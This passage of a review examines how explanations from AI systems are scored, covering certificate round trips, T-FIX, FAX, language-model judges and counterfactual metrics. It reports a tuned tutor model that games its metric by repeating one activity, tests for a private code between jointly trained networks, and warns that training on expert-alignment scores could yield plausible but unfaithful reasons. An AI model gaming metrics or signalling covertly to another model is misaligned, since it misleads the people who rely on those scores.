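The best single setting preserved 94% of the facts on average, yet 38% of its explanations were unsound. This is possible because added facts do not lower coverage. If a rebuilt certificate contains all five original facts and a sixth that is false, its coverage is 5/5 = 100%, but its soundness is 5/6, so the explanation fails.

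The clearest example is a category called YES/witness_pair, whose certificates show that a process can meet two requirements together. Its mean coverage was 1.00, but only six of its 35 explanations were sound. Nearly all the others must have included every true fact and at least one false one. A compliance officer who checked only for missing facts would have accepted them.

Rodriguez and colleagues reached 90.0% by running the same trained network with 37 different settings. The settings vary the saved version of the network, the number of candidate texts it considers at once, and whether it can use its full vocabulary. For some categories, the system always uses one setting that did well on separate validation data. For the others, it tries all 37 and keeps the explanation whose rebuilt certificate has the highest coverage.

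The same comparison program therefore helps choose the explanation and then grades it. This is reasonable in practice, since the original certificate is always available, but it favours texts that the second network happens to read well. It is also unclear how coverage alone could have produced some of the gains. In YES/witness_pair, the number of sound explanations rose from six to 29, although coverage was already 1.00 with the single setting. Sound and unsound texts must often have tied for the highest coverage, so the result depended on how the system broke ties.

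Some of the category percentages do not match the counts. The study reports 29 out of 35 as 83% in one category and 87% in another. Its percentages are more consistent with 30 cases per category than with 35. The counts are safer to use because they add up to the published totals.

For the held-out test, the researchers trained on three of the four templates in each category, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until they had held out every template once. Soundness fell from 90.0% to 82.4%, so some of the original success depended on familiar wording. Every certificate used the same 207 named states, so the test did not include unfamiliar content.

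The 42 explanations that were still unsound after the choice among settings failed in three ways:

- In 20, the states were correct but at least one had the wrong role.
- In 14, the text left out part of a sequence. The second network then rebuilt a shorter sequence, and the comparison program counted some of its contents as false.
- In eight, the wording around the names was wrong, for example because it described a loop as the path leading to it.

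The first group are slot errors, and the last group are closer to using the wrong template. In 33 of the 42 cases, the rebuilt certificate contained only one wrong fact.

### What the round trip can miss

The second network also makes mistakes. When given correct explanations taken directly from the templates, it rebuilt the certificate without a wrong fact 96.4% of the time. Some explanations may therefore have failed only because the second network misread them, so Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound. But the second network could also rebuild the right certificate from a wrong or ambiguous text, which would make the score too high. The researchers trained the two networks together, so the second may have learned which facts the first network's wording usually corresponds to.

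To test whether the networks had developed a private code, the researchers altered the texts from the best single setting before the second network read them. Shuffling the words reduced the number of sound results from 259 to 26, swapping two state names reduced it to 72, and replacing all the content with random words reduced it to zero. The second network therefore relied on the words and their order. Some of the 72 may have passed because the swap did not change the meaning, as when both names were in a set whose order does not matter. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out subtler forms of cooperation between the networks.

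The list of facts also omits the verdict. The extraction rules cover states, their roles, and numbers such as the depth of a search, but an explanation of the settlement path could state the wrong verdict and still score 5/5.

Rodriguez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if someone could rebuild the certificate from it. This works for formal verification because the certificate is the evidence for the verdict, so a text that matches it gives the actual reasons for the verdict. A learned classifier has no such record. If the telescope classifier came with a feature list, the same method could check whether a sentence matched the list, but not whether the list reflected what the classifier did.

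### Text-similarity scores

Explanations can be scored with less effort by comparing them with a reference text. Rodriguez and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses a language model to convert the words of both texts into numbers, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1. The average F1 was 0.95 for sound explanations and 0.88 for unsound ones, so a score that looks high on its own can still belong to an unsound explanation.

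The unsound explanations scored so well because most of their words were right. One of the study's examples describes a failed proof with a "base set" and a "step set" of states. The explanation put RegCheck in the step set, where TransactionLog belonged. Correcting that name changes only one of the 29 words. Both names also appear elsewhere in the corrected text, so even the wrong name matches a word there. The shared template wording raises the score further, since phrases such as "the base set contains" match whether or not the right names follow.

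Li, Fang and Lou (2023), in *Retro-BLEU*, adapted another text-similarity score to chemistry. BLEU, which is common in machine translation, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference. Retro-BLEU treats a synthesis route as a sequence of reaction templates and measures how many pairs of consecutive templates also occur in known routes. If f is that share, n is the number of steps and L is an expected length, the score is

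exp(L / max(L, n)) + exp(f).

With L = 3, a three-step route with two familiar pairs scores e + e ≈ 5.4. A six-step route with three familiar pairs out of five scores e^0.5 + e^0.6 ≈ 3.5.

In one test set, 70% of the template pairs in patent routes were familiar, compared with 24% in the first-choice routes of a common search program. When Li and colleagues included all of the program's routes, which were on average more than twice as long, the share rose to 29%. They suspect that longer routes pick up familiar pairs by chance, including through unnecessary steps, so the score penalises length. The measure separates patent routes from generated ones fairly well, but a workable new route would score lower for being new. Li and colleagues stress that only a laboratory experiment can confirm that a reaction works.

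### An uneven comparison with language models

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). In each of the 16 pairings, one model explained the certificate from a few examples and the other rebuilt it. The best result, 76.1%, came from using Claude Opus 4.5 for both roles. The researchers conclude that their trained system, which scored 90.0%, is better suited to the task.

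But the language models had one attempt per certificate, while the small network had up to 37 in many categories, and the comparison program chose among them. With one setting, the small network reached 61.7%, well below the best pair. If a second attempt by the language models succeeded 76.1% of the time regardless of the first, and the program always recognised a sound explanation, two attempts would reach 1 − 0.239² ≈ 94%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that fails on a certificate once is likely to fail on it again.

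Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models could use the same strategy, but they did not test this. They argue that it would be too slow and expensive, since 37 attempts would take about six minutes and cost $0.74 per certificate, compared with about 0.2 seconds and no usage fee for their own system. This is a good argument about speed and cost, but it does not show that the small network writes more accurate explanations than a language model given the same number of attempts.

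The scoring also penalised harmless spelling differences. One language model's explanation was counted as unsound because it wrote "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure". The capital P would not mislead a compliance officer, and software could correct it by checking the list of 207 names. The small network avoids the problem by copying names. The study does not report how many of the language models' failures were harmless misspellings, but it lists misspelt names as one of their three main types of error, along with missing states and states in the wrong role.

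### Whether compliance officers understand the text

The evidence that people can understand the explanations is much weaker than the evidence about soundness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that workflow owners confirmed the texts were understandable, useful for deciding what to do, and suitable for compliance reports. They do not say how many owners they asked, which explanations the owners read, or whether any of these were unsound.

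One template reports that a set of states "is closed under all transitions and excludes unsafe states". A workflow owner might approve of this sentence without knowing that it means the process can never leave the set, and so can never reach an unsafe state. A comprehension test could ask which states the process can reach from a given starting point, but Rodriguez and colleagues leave formal human evaluation to future work.

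## Turning experts' criteria into an automatic score

An evaluator can score expert alignment automatically without a certificate for each decision. Experts list the evidence that a good explanation should appeal to, once for the whole task, and a language model checks each new explanation against the list. The experts do not have to read the new explanations, so the method can score thousands of them.

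### Groups of features

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to explanations made of groups of input features, such as regions of an image. For each of six tasks, a function based on expert knowledge scores every group between 0 and 1. One task uses maps of how matter is spread through the universe. A region scores well if it is all void (nearly empty space) or all cluster (densely packed matter), because cosmologists reason about these structures separately. In images of gallbladder surgery, a group's score is its best overlap with any organ surgeons have outlined.

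FIX scores the whole explanation by averaging over features. Each feature gets the average score of the groups that contain it, and a feature in no group gets 0, so FIX penalises explanations that leave features out. Suppose an image of 100 pixels shows two organs, one of 60 pixels and one of 40. An explanation that perfectly outlines only the larger organ scores 0.6, and adding a perfect outline of the other raises the score to 1.

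The score does not always separate good groups from bad ones. On the matter maps, randomly chosen groups scored 0.551 and the best method scored 0.559. On the surgical images, treating the whole image as one group scored 0.465, although such a group, like a catch-all explanation, picks out nothing specific. The best method for finding meaningful regions scored only 0.364.

### From a list of criteria to a score

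T-FIX, which Havaldar and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, extends the approach to free text. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, from classifying astronomical objects to predicting sepsis. For each task, OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted criteria with citations. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and reworded criteria, but left about 90% of the drafted ones unchanged. One criterion for sepsis is that a blood lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L signals poor blood flow to the tissues.

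A language model, GPT-5-mini in the main experiments, then scores each explanation in five steps:

1. It splits the text into claims that each express one idea, and merges repetitions.
2. It discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. About 77% of claims pass. The rest score 0.
3. For each criterion, it gathers all the related claims into a group. A claim can belong to several groups.
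4. It labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
5. It gives each claim the highest score among its groups and averages over all the claims, including the discarded ones.

If the explanation contains n claims, K(i) is the set of criteria whose groups include claim i, and s(k) is the score of the group for criterion k, then

aᵢ = max s(k) over all k in K(i), or 0 if K(i) is empty

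T-FIX score = (1/n) Σ aᵢ.

The grouping step came from the experts. An early version scored every claim separately, but one common checklist for sepsis requires at least two abnormal signs, so a fever in one sentence and a fast heart rate in another meet it only together. Grouping also gives every claim in a group the same score, so a weak claim can get full credit because of the strong ones grouped with it.

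The researchers also abandoned a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Nobody could say how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6, and the model's scores changed from run to run.

The method is inexpensive. The whole project cost about $1,500, or about nine cents for each of the 16,800 explanations in the main experiments.

### A higher score for saying less

Suppose a model classifies an object as a type Ia supernova, a kind of exploding star, from its light curve, which is a plot of brightness over time. Its explanation contains five claims:

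| Claim | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The object brightened quickly and faded slowly." | Complete match with the criterion on rates of rise and decline | 1 |
| "Its red light shows a second peak." | Complete match with the criterion on secondary peaks | 1 |
| "It stayed bright for some time." | Partial match with the criterion on duration, because it gives no figure | 0.5 |
| "Its brightness does not vary periodically." | No match with the criterion on periodic light curves | 0 |
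| "It lies in a spiral galaxy." | Discarded, because the light curve cannot show this | 0 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5. If the model deletes the last three claims, the score becomes (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

Deleting the spiral galaxy claim is an improvement, since it has no support. But the deletion also removes a true statement about duration and a good reason to rule out a pulsating star. Deleting any claim that scores below the average raises the average, and an explanation with a single perfect claim scores 1. The T-FIX score is a form of precision with no matching recall, so, like precision in the Formula 1 study, it can be higher for explanations that say less. FIX avoided this by giving a 0 to every feature that the explanation left out.

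Dividing by the number of criteria would not solve the problem, because no object should meet all seven criteria for this task. A supernova, for example, should not have a periodic light curve. Someone would have to decide which criteria apply to each case, which T-FIX is meant to avoid. It would partly help if the evaluator published the number of criteria met alongside the score. The five-claim explanation meets two criteria completely and one partially, while the shortened one meets only two.

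Havaldar and colleagues measure breadth only across a whole dataset, using the entropy of the criteria that appear in the explanations. Entropy is high when many criteria appear about equally often, and tasks with high entropy also tended to have high scores. But entropy would be at its maximum even if each explanation named just one criterion, and so was incomplete, as long as all the criteria appeared equally often. The comparison between tasks also favours those with more criteria. Entropy can reach log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 bits for politeness, which has 19 criteria, but only log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits for sepsis, which has nine.

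This weakness probably had little effect on the published scores, because most of the prompts asked for three to five sentences and nothing rewarded the models for shortening their answers. It would matter more if a developer used the score to choose between models or to train one.

### Checks by students and experts

To validate the five steps, six annotators checked 35 explanations, five per task, with two annotators for each. They were doctoral students in machine learning and also authors of the study, although the experts had taught them how to judge explanations in each field. A correct result counted as 1 and a borderline one as 0.5:

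| Step | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 94% | 0.72 |
| Discarding and grouping claims | 87% | 0.40 |
| Labelling the match with a criterion | 92% | 0.41 |

The annotators reviewed the model's output instead of scoring the explanations from scratch, which makes it easier to agree with the model. Agreement between annotators was only moderate on the two steps that require the most knowledge of the field.

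The experts also examined 10 to 20 scored examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, but the study does not report agreement rates. One objection was that GPT-5-mini gave full credit to the claim that a decline at all wavelengths supports a type Ia supernova, although many short-lived events fade in this way. Another was that it treated the word "we" in one message as a sign of solidarity when the writer was referring to an institution. The cardiology expert found that the scores were often right but the model's reasons were sometimes incomplete or slightly wrong.

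The scores also depend on which language model does the scoring. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rescored the explanations that GPT-5-mini had scored, the rankings were broadly similar for some tasks, and Havaldar and colleagues conclude that the method is robust. But GPT-5.2 Pro's explanations of surgical images ranked last of six when GPT-5-mini scored them (0.54), second with Gemini (0.68) and first with Qwen (0.69). A developer choosing a model for surgeons could therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on the scoring model.

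### Results by field

The researchers tested six language models on about 100 examples per task, with four ways of asking for an explanation. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the 24 combinations:

| Task | Criteria | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from a matter map | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Classifying an astronomical object | 7 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
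| Rating politeness | 19 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Naming the emotion in a comment | 18 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Marking where it is safe to cut in gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis | 9 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

No model was best at everything. Asking the models to reason step by step, question themselves or break the task into smaller questions did not consistently help.

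Havaldar and colleagues attribute the low medical scores to the difficulty of clinical reasoning, but part of the gap may come from the criteria. One emotion criterion is whether the tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which almost any sensible explanation will address, while the sepsis criteria specify laboratory values and blood pressures. Jin and colleagues warned that FIX scores are not comparable between tasks for a similar reason.

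The sepsis criteria also list only signs of danger, but half of the patients in the test were not at high risk. A good explanation for such a patient would mention a normal temperature and lactate level. The study's examples suggest that such claims can score 0, as happened with a light curve that was not periodic. If explanations averaged 0.8 for "yes" predictions and 0.1 for "no" predictions, and the model gave each answer half of the time, the overall average would be 0.45, close to the published scores. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether their scores differed in this way, and the experts could add criteria for patients who are not at high risk.

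### Expert reasoning and correct answers

A model's accuracy was not consistently related to its expert alignment, and most correlations between the two were small or not statistically significant. For example, GPT-5-mini's explanations of astronomical objects scored 0.89 for expert alignment, but it classified only 19% of the objects correctly, compared with about 7% for guessing among 14 classes. An explanation can cite the right kind of evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the astronomers' survey of Gemini, by contrast, descriptions of correctly labelled candidates tended to get higher ratings.

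The result does not rule out a weak link. With 100 examples, the researchers had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified about 4% of the astronomical objects correctly when asked for a simple explanation, so there were hardly any correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. The safest conclusion is that a high T-FIX score is not a reason to trust the label.

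### Whether the draft steers the experts

If experts leave 90% of a draft unchanged, the draft may be excellent, or the experts may have accepted criteria that they would not have written themselves. People also notice a wrong item on a list more easily than a missing one. T-FIX cannot show which explanation is right because no experts wrote criteria without seeing a draft.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence. It compares criteria written separately by five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten laypeople and five language models. For advice about breakfast cereal, one dietitian's criteria required less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein, while a language model's criteria required only "a detailed assessment" of the added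 sugar. The models' criteria mostly repeated what was in the prompt, while the experts' added knowledge from outside it.

The participants first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three answers by language models. The criteria from all three sources became more alike after this revision, because everyone responded to what the answers contained. A draft may influence experts who start from it in the same way. However, no expert in this study edited a model's criteria, and the models were older and had minimal instructions. The o3 drafts drew on a literature search, and the final T-FIX lists include many precise thresholds.

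A better test would be to have each expert write a short list of criteria before seeing the draft, then count how many of those the draft lacks. The evaluator could also insert a plausible but wrong criterion and see whether the experts remove it. Havaldar and colleagues make expert review optional in their instructions for new fields, but without it the score would measure agreement with one language model's view of the field, as judged by another model.

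### Familiar reasons and the reasons the model used

A new discovery will lower the score, as the unfamiliar term in the law of gravity does. This is a particular problem for the matter maps. Cosmologists use machine learning on these maps partly because they do not know how to measure the two quantities directly, and they hope to learn which structures are important.

Havaldar and colleagues designed the criteria to be replaceable, so experts can add a new one once they accept a finding. Until then, it would help to separate two kinds of claim that now both score 0: claims the input does not support, which are defects, and claims the input supports but no criterion covers. An expert should look at the second kind, because they may be irrelevant or new.

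The score can also be higher for an explanation that omits what the model used. If the earlier classifier, which relies only on distance from the detector's edge, labels a streak near the edge an artefact, the explanation "The source is elongated and the reference image is empty" could score 1. The correct explanation, "The source is within 20 pixels of the edge", could score 0. An explanation that gave all three facts would then score 2/3, and deleting the classifier's actual reason would raise the score to 1. The filtering step does not prevent this, because the language model compares the claims with the image and the label but never runs the classifier.

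The study suggests, among other future work, training language models to write expert-aligned explanations. If the training rewarded only this score, the models could learn to give reasons that experts like even if those reasons did not affect the answer. The evaluator would need a separate test of faithfulness.

### Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

Such a test can use a language model in place of a person. The language model reads the explanation and predicts what the explained model will do with a changed input. Running the explained model on that input then shows whether the prediction was right. If the test moved the streak from the edge of the detector to the middle, a reader of the first explanation would predict the wrong label, so the explanation would fail despite its perfect T-FIX score.

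In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (May 2026), Kim, Mun and colleagues used this approach to study agentic explanations, in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results. They trained three agents to play Crafter, a game about exploring and gathering resources. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one avoided attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about the agents' behaviour, such as why an agent made a pickaxe and not a sword.

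For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions, each specifying a change to the game and the action that the agent should then take. The score is the share of predictions that came true. The researchers also developed a method called FAX, which splits a draft explanation into claims, tests doubtful ones by changing the game and running the agent, and removes or rewrites those that fail. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

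| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with tests of individual claims (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

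A language model also rated relevance and fluency, but its ratings were nearly the same for the last four rows. The improvement came from testing the claims on the agent, not from asking the model to reconsider its draft.

The figure of 0.46 is not the share of true statements, and it is not very stable. When the researchers scored the FAX explanations again, the language model wrote different predictions and the average fell to 0.40. FAX still beat general reflection by 0.22 in that second run, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.28, so the ranking is more reliable than the score.

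The tests also differ between explanations, because the predictions depend on what each explanation claims. An explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. FAX may have a further advantage because it tests its claims with the same kind of change to the game as the benchmark. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of situations that does not depend on the explanation. This would also reveal omissions, because an explanation that left out an important behaviour would lead to wrong predictions wherever that behaviour mattered.

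A language model's prior knowledge can inflate the scores too. The researchers also explained models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk from well-known datasets, where random explanations would score 0.5. A language model without tools, which never consulted the explained models, scored 0.74, slightly more than the 0.70 for FAX, presumably because it already knew that high glucose suggests diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models, FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to the study's table, or 0.68 according to its text. The drop came mainly from the reoffending data, and its score on diabetes rose. An evaluator can detect this problem by having the language model make the same predictions without any explanation and subtracting that score from its score with explanations.

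No people took part. A language model may be able to use an explanation that an astronomer would find unreadable, so correct predictions are evidence that the explanation is faithful, not that people can understand it.

### Language models as judges

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can replace human judges. In the study, 38 people, mostly researchers and students, classified irises as one of two species from four measurements. They saw a LIME feature list, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They also rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model did the same tasks 38 times each.

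People and both models gave lower ratings when there was no explanation. Whether the models otherwise agreed with people depended on the type of explanation. GPT-4o's average ratings of the LIME lists did not differ significantly from people's on any of the five items, but its ratings of the similar flowers differed on four. For Mistral it was the other way round. Understandability was the only item on which neither model differed significantly from people for either type, and with 38 people, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models agreed with them.

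The predictions differed more. People's accuracy depended significantly on whether they had an explanation, while GPT-4o's did not. An evaluator who used GPT-4o instead of people would have concluded that the explanations made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human judges but not yet replace them. Newer models than these two may do better, but an evaluator would have to check each one against people.

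Running one model 38 times also can't replace asking 38 people, because the repeated answers show how consistent the model is, not how much readers differ. The study's F statistic compares the variation between types of explanation with the variation among answers about the same type. For understandability, it was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. On a five-point scale, F can be that high only if the standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers about the same type was below about 0.2 points.

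The experiment was also easy for a judge. The researchers chose six flowers whose explanations pointed to the right species, so neither the people nor the models had to notice a wrong explanation.

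## Checking automatic scores against experts

An automatic score can replace expert judgement only if someone has compared the two, and teams often have no expert judgements. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate generated explanations. Those in industry almost always relied on automatic judges because they needed results quickly and human ratings were rarely feasible. Academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor had people rate a small subset of the data and compared their ratings with the automatic scores for the rest.

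### How to run the comparison

The experts and the program should score the same explanations for the same property. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied automatic scores for long research reports written by AI systems. One of these, answer recall, is the share of necessary points that a report covers, much like reason coverage. They compared it with the judgements of four computer scientists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the score and the experts put every pair of reports in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Tau was 0.00 when the experts chose the report they preferred overall, but 0.49 when they rated how fully each report covered what they expected. An evaluator who asked only for overall preferences would have missed this agreement about coverage.

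The evaluator should then compare the results case by case, using individual explanations, and system by system, using each system's average. A score must agree with experts case by case if it is used to flag single bad explanations, but it only needs to put the averages in the right order if it is used to choose between systems. In a larger set of comparisons by Hwang and colleagues, tau was 0.25 case by case and 0.40 system by system. There were only six systems, and leaving one out raised the system-by-system tau to 0.70.

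If an automatic score ranks a few very different systems as experts do, that is only weak evidence that the score is reliable. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) tests systems that translate mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. Ranking six systems by how often Lean accepted their output gave almost the same order as the experts' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.99), although Lean can accept a statement that means the wrong thing. The acceptance rates ranged from 4.5% to 55.6%, so the systems were easy to tell apart. Automatic scores can put the wrong system first when the systems are closer in quality. In *Vichara* (2026), legal experts rated explanations of predicted court judgments, 25 from each of four language models. The experts rated GPT-4o-mini highest, but Qwen2.5-7B came first on most of the automatic text-similarity scores.

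Evaluators need to set aside some cases while choosing an automatic score, then test the chosen score on them. If they try 20 independent, useless scores on the same cases, the chance that at least one correlates significantly with the experts' ratings at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The evaluator should also repeat the check whenever developers have tuned a system to the score. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) show what can happen otherwise. Their metric scores an AI tutor's lesson plans from −1 to 1. Each plan has five activities, and the metric judges every choice, such as how much guidance to give, by how well it suits the learner. The researchers took the 30 lowest-scoring plans and trained a model to do better on the metric. Thirty-one educators rated the plans before and after, without knowing what had changed:

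| | Metric before | Metric after | Rating before (1 to 5) | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected plans | 0.05 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The metric scores each activity separately and averages the results, so a plan scores highest by repeating the best-scoring activity five times. The tuned model did this in every case. It also beat the untuned model on 200 new learners, scoring 0.42 against 0.30, so testing on new cases would not have exposed the problem without new ratings. Ratings may also have fallen partly because the tuned model wrote generic descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner.

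### How noisy ratings limit the correlation

Experts' ratings contain random error, so even an automatic score that measured quality perfectly would not match them exactly. Suppose the true quality of a set of explanations has variance 0.3, and each rating adds random error with variance 0.9. Averaging three ratings cuts the error variance to 0.3. The reliability of this average, measured by the ICC, is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5.

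Let T be the true quality and Y the average rating. The errors have nothing to do with T, so the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T. A score that equalled T would therefore have a correlation with the ratings of

r_max = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, proves this result for essay marking. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) extends it to data where some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. If V is the variance of the items' average ratings, and item i has mᵢ ratings with a variance of sᵢ², then

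ceiling = √(1 − E/V), where E is the average of sᵢ²/mᵢ over all items.

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. One of the datasets contains ratings of how intense 60 songs felt. The averages from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.50, so no program could be expected to correlate with either half at more than about 0.71.

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be if the ratings had no random error. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's estimates of how safe places feel and people's ratings. The ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation is 0.262 / 0.737 ≈ 0.36. Noisy ratings therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the model and people.

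The agreement between two experts is too low a limit for an automatic score, though evaluators often use it, because a single rating contains more error than an average. In one of Uto's simulations with very noisy raters, two raters had a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other, while a perfect scorer reached 0.80 against their average. For a score that is meant to replace one expert, Uto proposes a lower target, the square root of the product of the reliabilities of a single rating and of the average. In the example above, a single rating has a reliability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, so the target is a correlation of √(0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.35. One more expert from the same pool would do no better than this.

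Comparing automatic scores with expert ratings can show almost nothing when the experts give nearly all explanations the same rating. Before the tutor was tuned, 90% of the educators' ratings were 4 or 5, and the educators did not agree on which plans were better. The metric's correlation with their ratings was −0.15, but even a perfect metric might not have done much better.

The ceiling also accounts only for random error. If all the experts prefer long explanations, their ratings will be reliable, and a score that rewards length will correlate with them for the wrong reason.

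### Seven metrics for counterfactual explanations

The most direct test of common metrics comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* by Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's output, for example "If this mushroom had no smell, the model would have labelled it edible". The researchers calculated seven metrics for each explanation:

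| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | How far the changed input is from the original |
| Closeness | How far the changed input is from similar training examples |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | How confidently two different models give the changed input the new label |
| Trust score | How much nearer the changed input is to training examples with the new label than to those with any other |
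| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five features, according to SHAP, belongs to the features that change |

The researchers selected 85 explanations, 30 about whether mushrooms are poisonous, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. They recruited 167 people online, who each rated 12 explanations, so about 24 people rated each one. Raters answered five questions about whether the model's label was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

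Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.31, 95% interval about 0.10 to 0.49, p = 0.004). It accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results differed greatly between datasets, which the pooled figures do not show. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Pooling the data can cancel out opposite effects, such as those of diversity for mushrooms and obesity.

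Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But on their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no", and they do not state whether they reversed it before calculating correlations. If they did not reverse it, the preferences run the other way and people liked explanations with high trust scores less, though the finding that the direction varies would still hold.

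Combining metrics did not reliably help predict ratings. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of statistical model and tested each on explanations left out of the fitting. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 for predictions worse than using the average rating for every explanation. The mean R² was negative even for the best type of model, random forests (−0.47), and was −1.25 for linear regression. Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. However, this was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

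These results are good evidence against using any of the seven metrics as a general replacement for people's ratings, but they do not show that the metrics are useless. For a correlation, the sample size is the number of explanations, however many people rate each one. With 30 explanations, a study has only about a 36% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. The researchers acknowledge that they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within each dataset. With so few cases, fitting a combination of the seven metrics would probably fail even if a useful one existed. The ratings had only modest reliability, which lowers every measured correlation.

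One method generated all the explanations, and none of the raters were recruited as domain experts. A mycologist would know which changes to a mushroom make sense, and might rate the explanations quite differently.

### When automatic scores disagree with one another

Automatic scores can also contradict each other, even when they are supposed to measure the same property. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the eight faithfulness criteria that Shanklin and colleagues examined, sometimes disagree. Some of the other criteria test whether the numbers in a feature list match the changes in the model's output.

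Suppose the telescope classifier labels a streak an artefact. Removing the elongation lowers the probability of this label by 30 percentage points, and removing the empty reference image lowers it by 28. Two feature lists try to report these effects:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated effect of elongation | 28 | 90 |
| Stated effect of the empty reference image | 30 | 10 |
| Average squared error of the stated effects (lower is better) | 4 | 1,962 |
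| Fall in probability when the top feature is removed (higher is better) | 28 | 30 |

List A gives nearly the right size for both effects but ranks them in the wrong order. List B ranks them correctly, but its sizes are far off. A therefore has the better error score, while B scores better on comprehensiveness when that is applied to the top feature.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that an error score of this kind can reverse the ranking given by comprehensiveness or by sufficiency, but they do not show how common such reversals are. They do not regard the disagreement as measurement error, so averaging the scores would not resolve it. An astronomer who wants to know the single most important feature should use comprehensiveness, while one who will use the numbers to predict the effect of a change should use the error score.

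An explanation's intended use may not determine every choice. US lenders, for instance, may select the principal reasons for a credit denial in more than one way. One official example compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another with all applicants, so the same applicant could receive different reasons.

Faithfulness scores need to be tested on models whose reasons are already known, as in the accuracy test of COMET, because expert ratings cannot show which score is right.

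### Fitting a score to human judgements

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve proxy metrics using about 80 examples with human judgements. A language model reads the task and some of the feedback, then writes new criteria for judging the outputs. The method adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48 existing ones, measures how well each candidate predicts the human judgements, and combines the best five into a weighted score.

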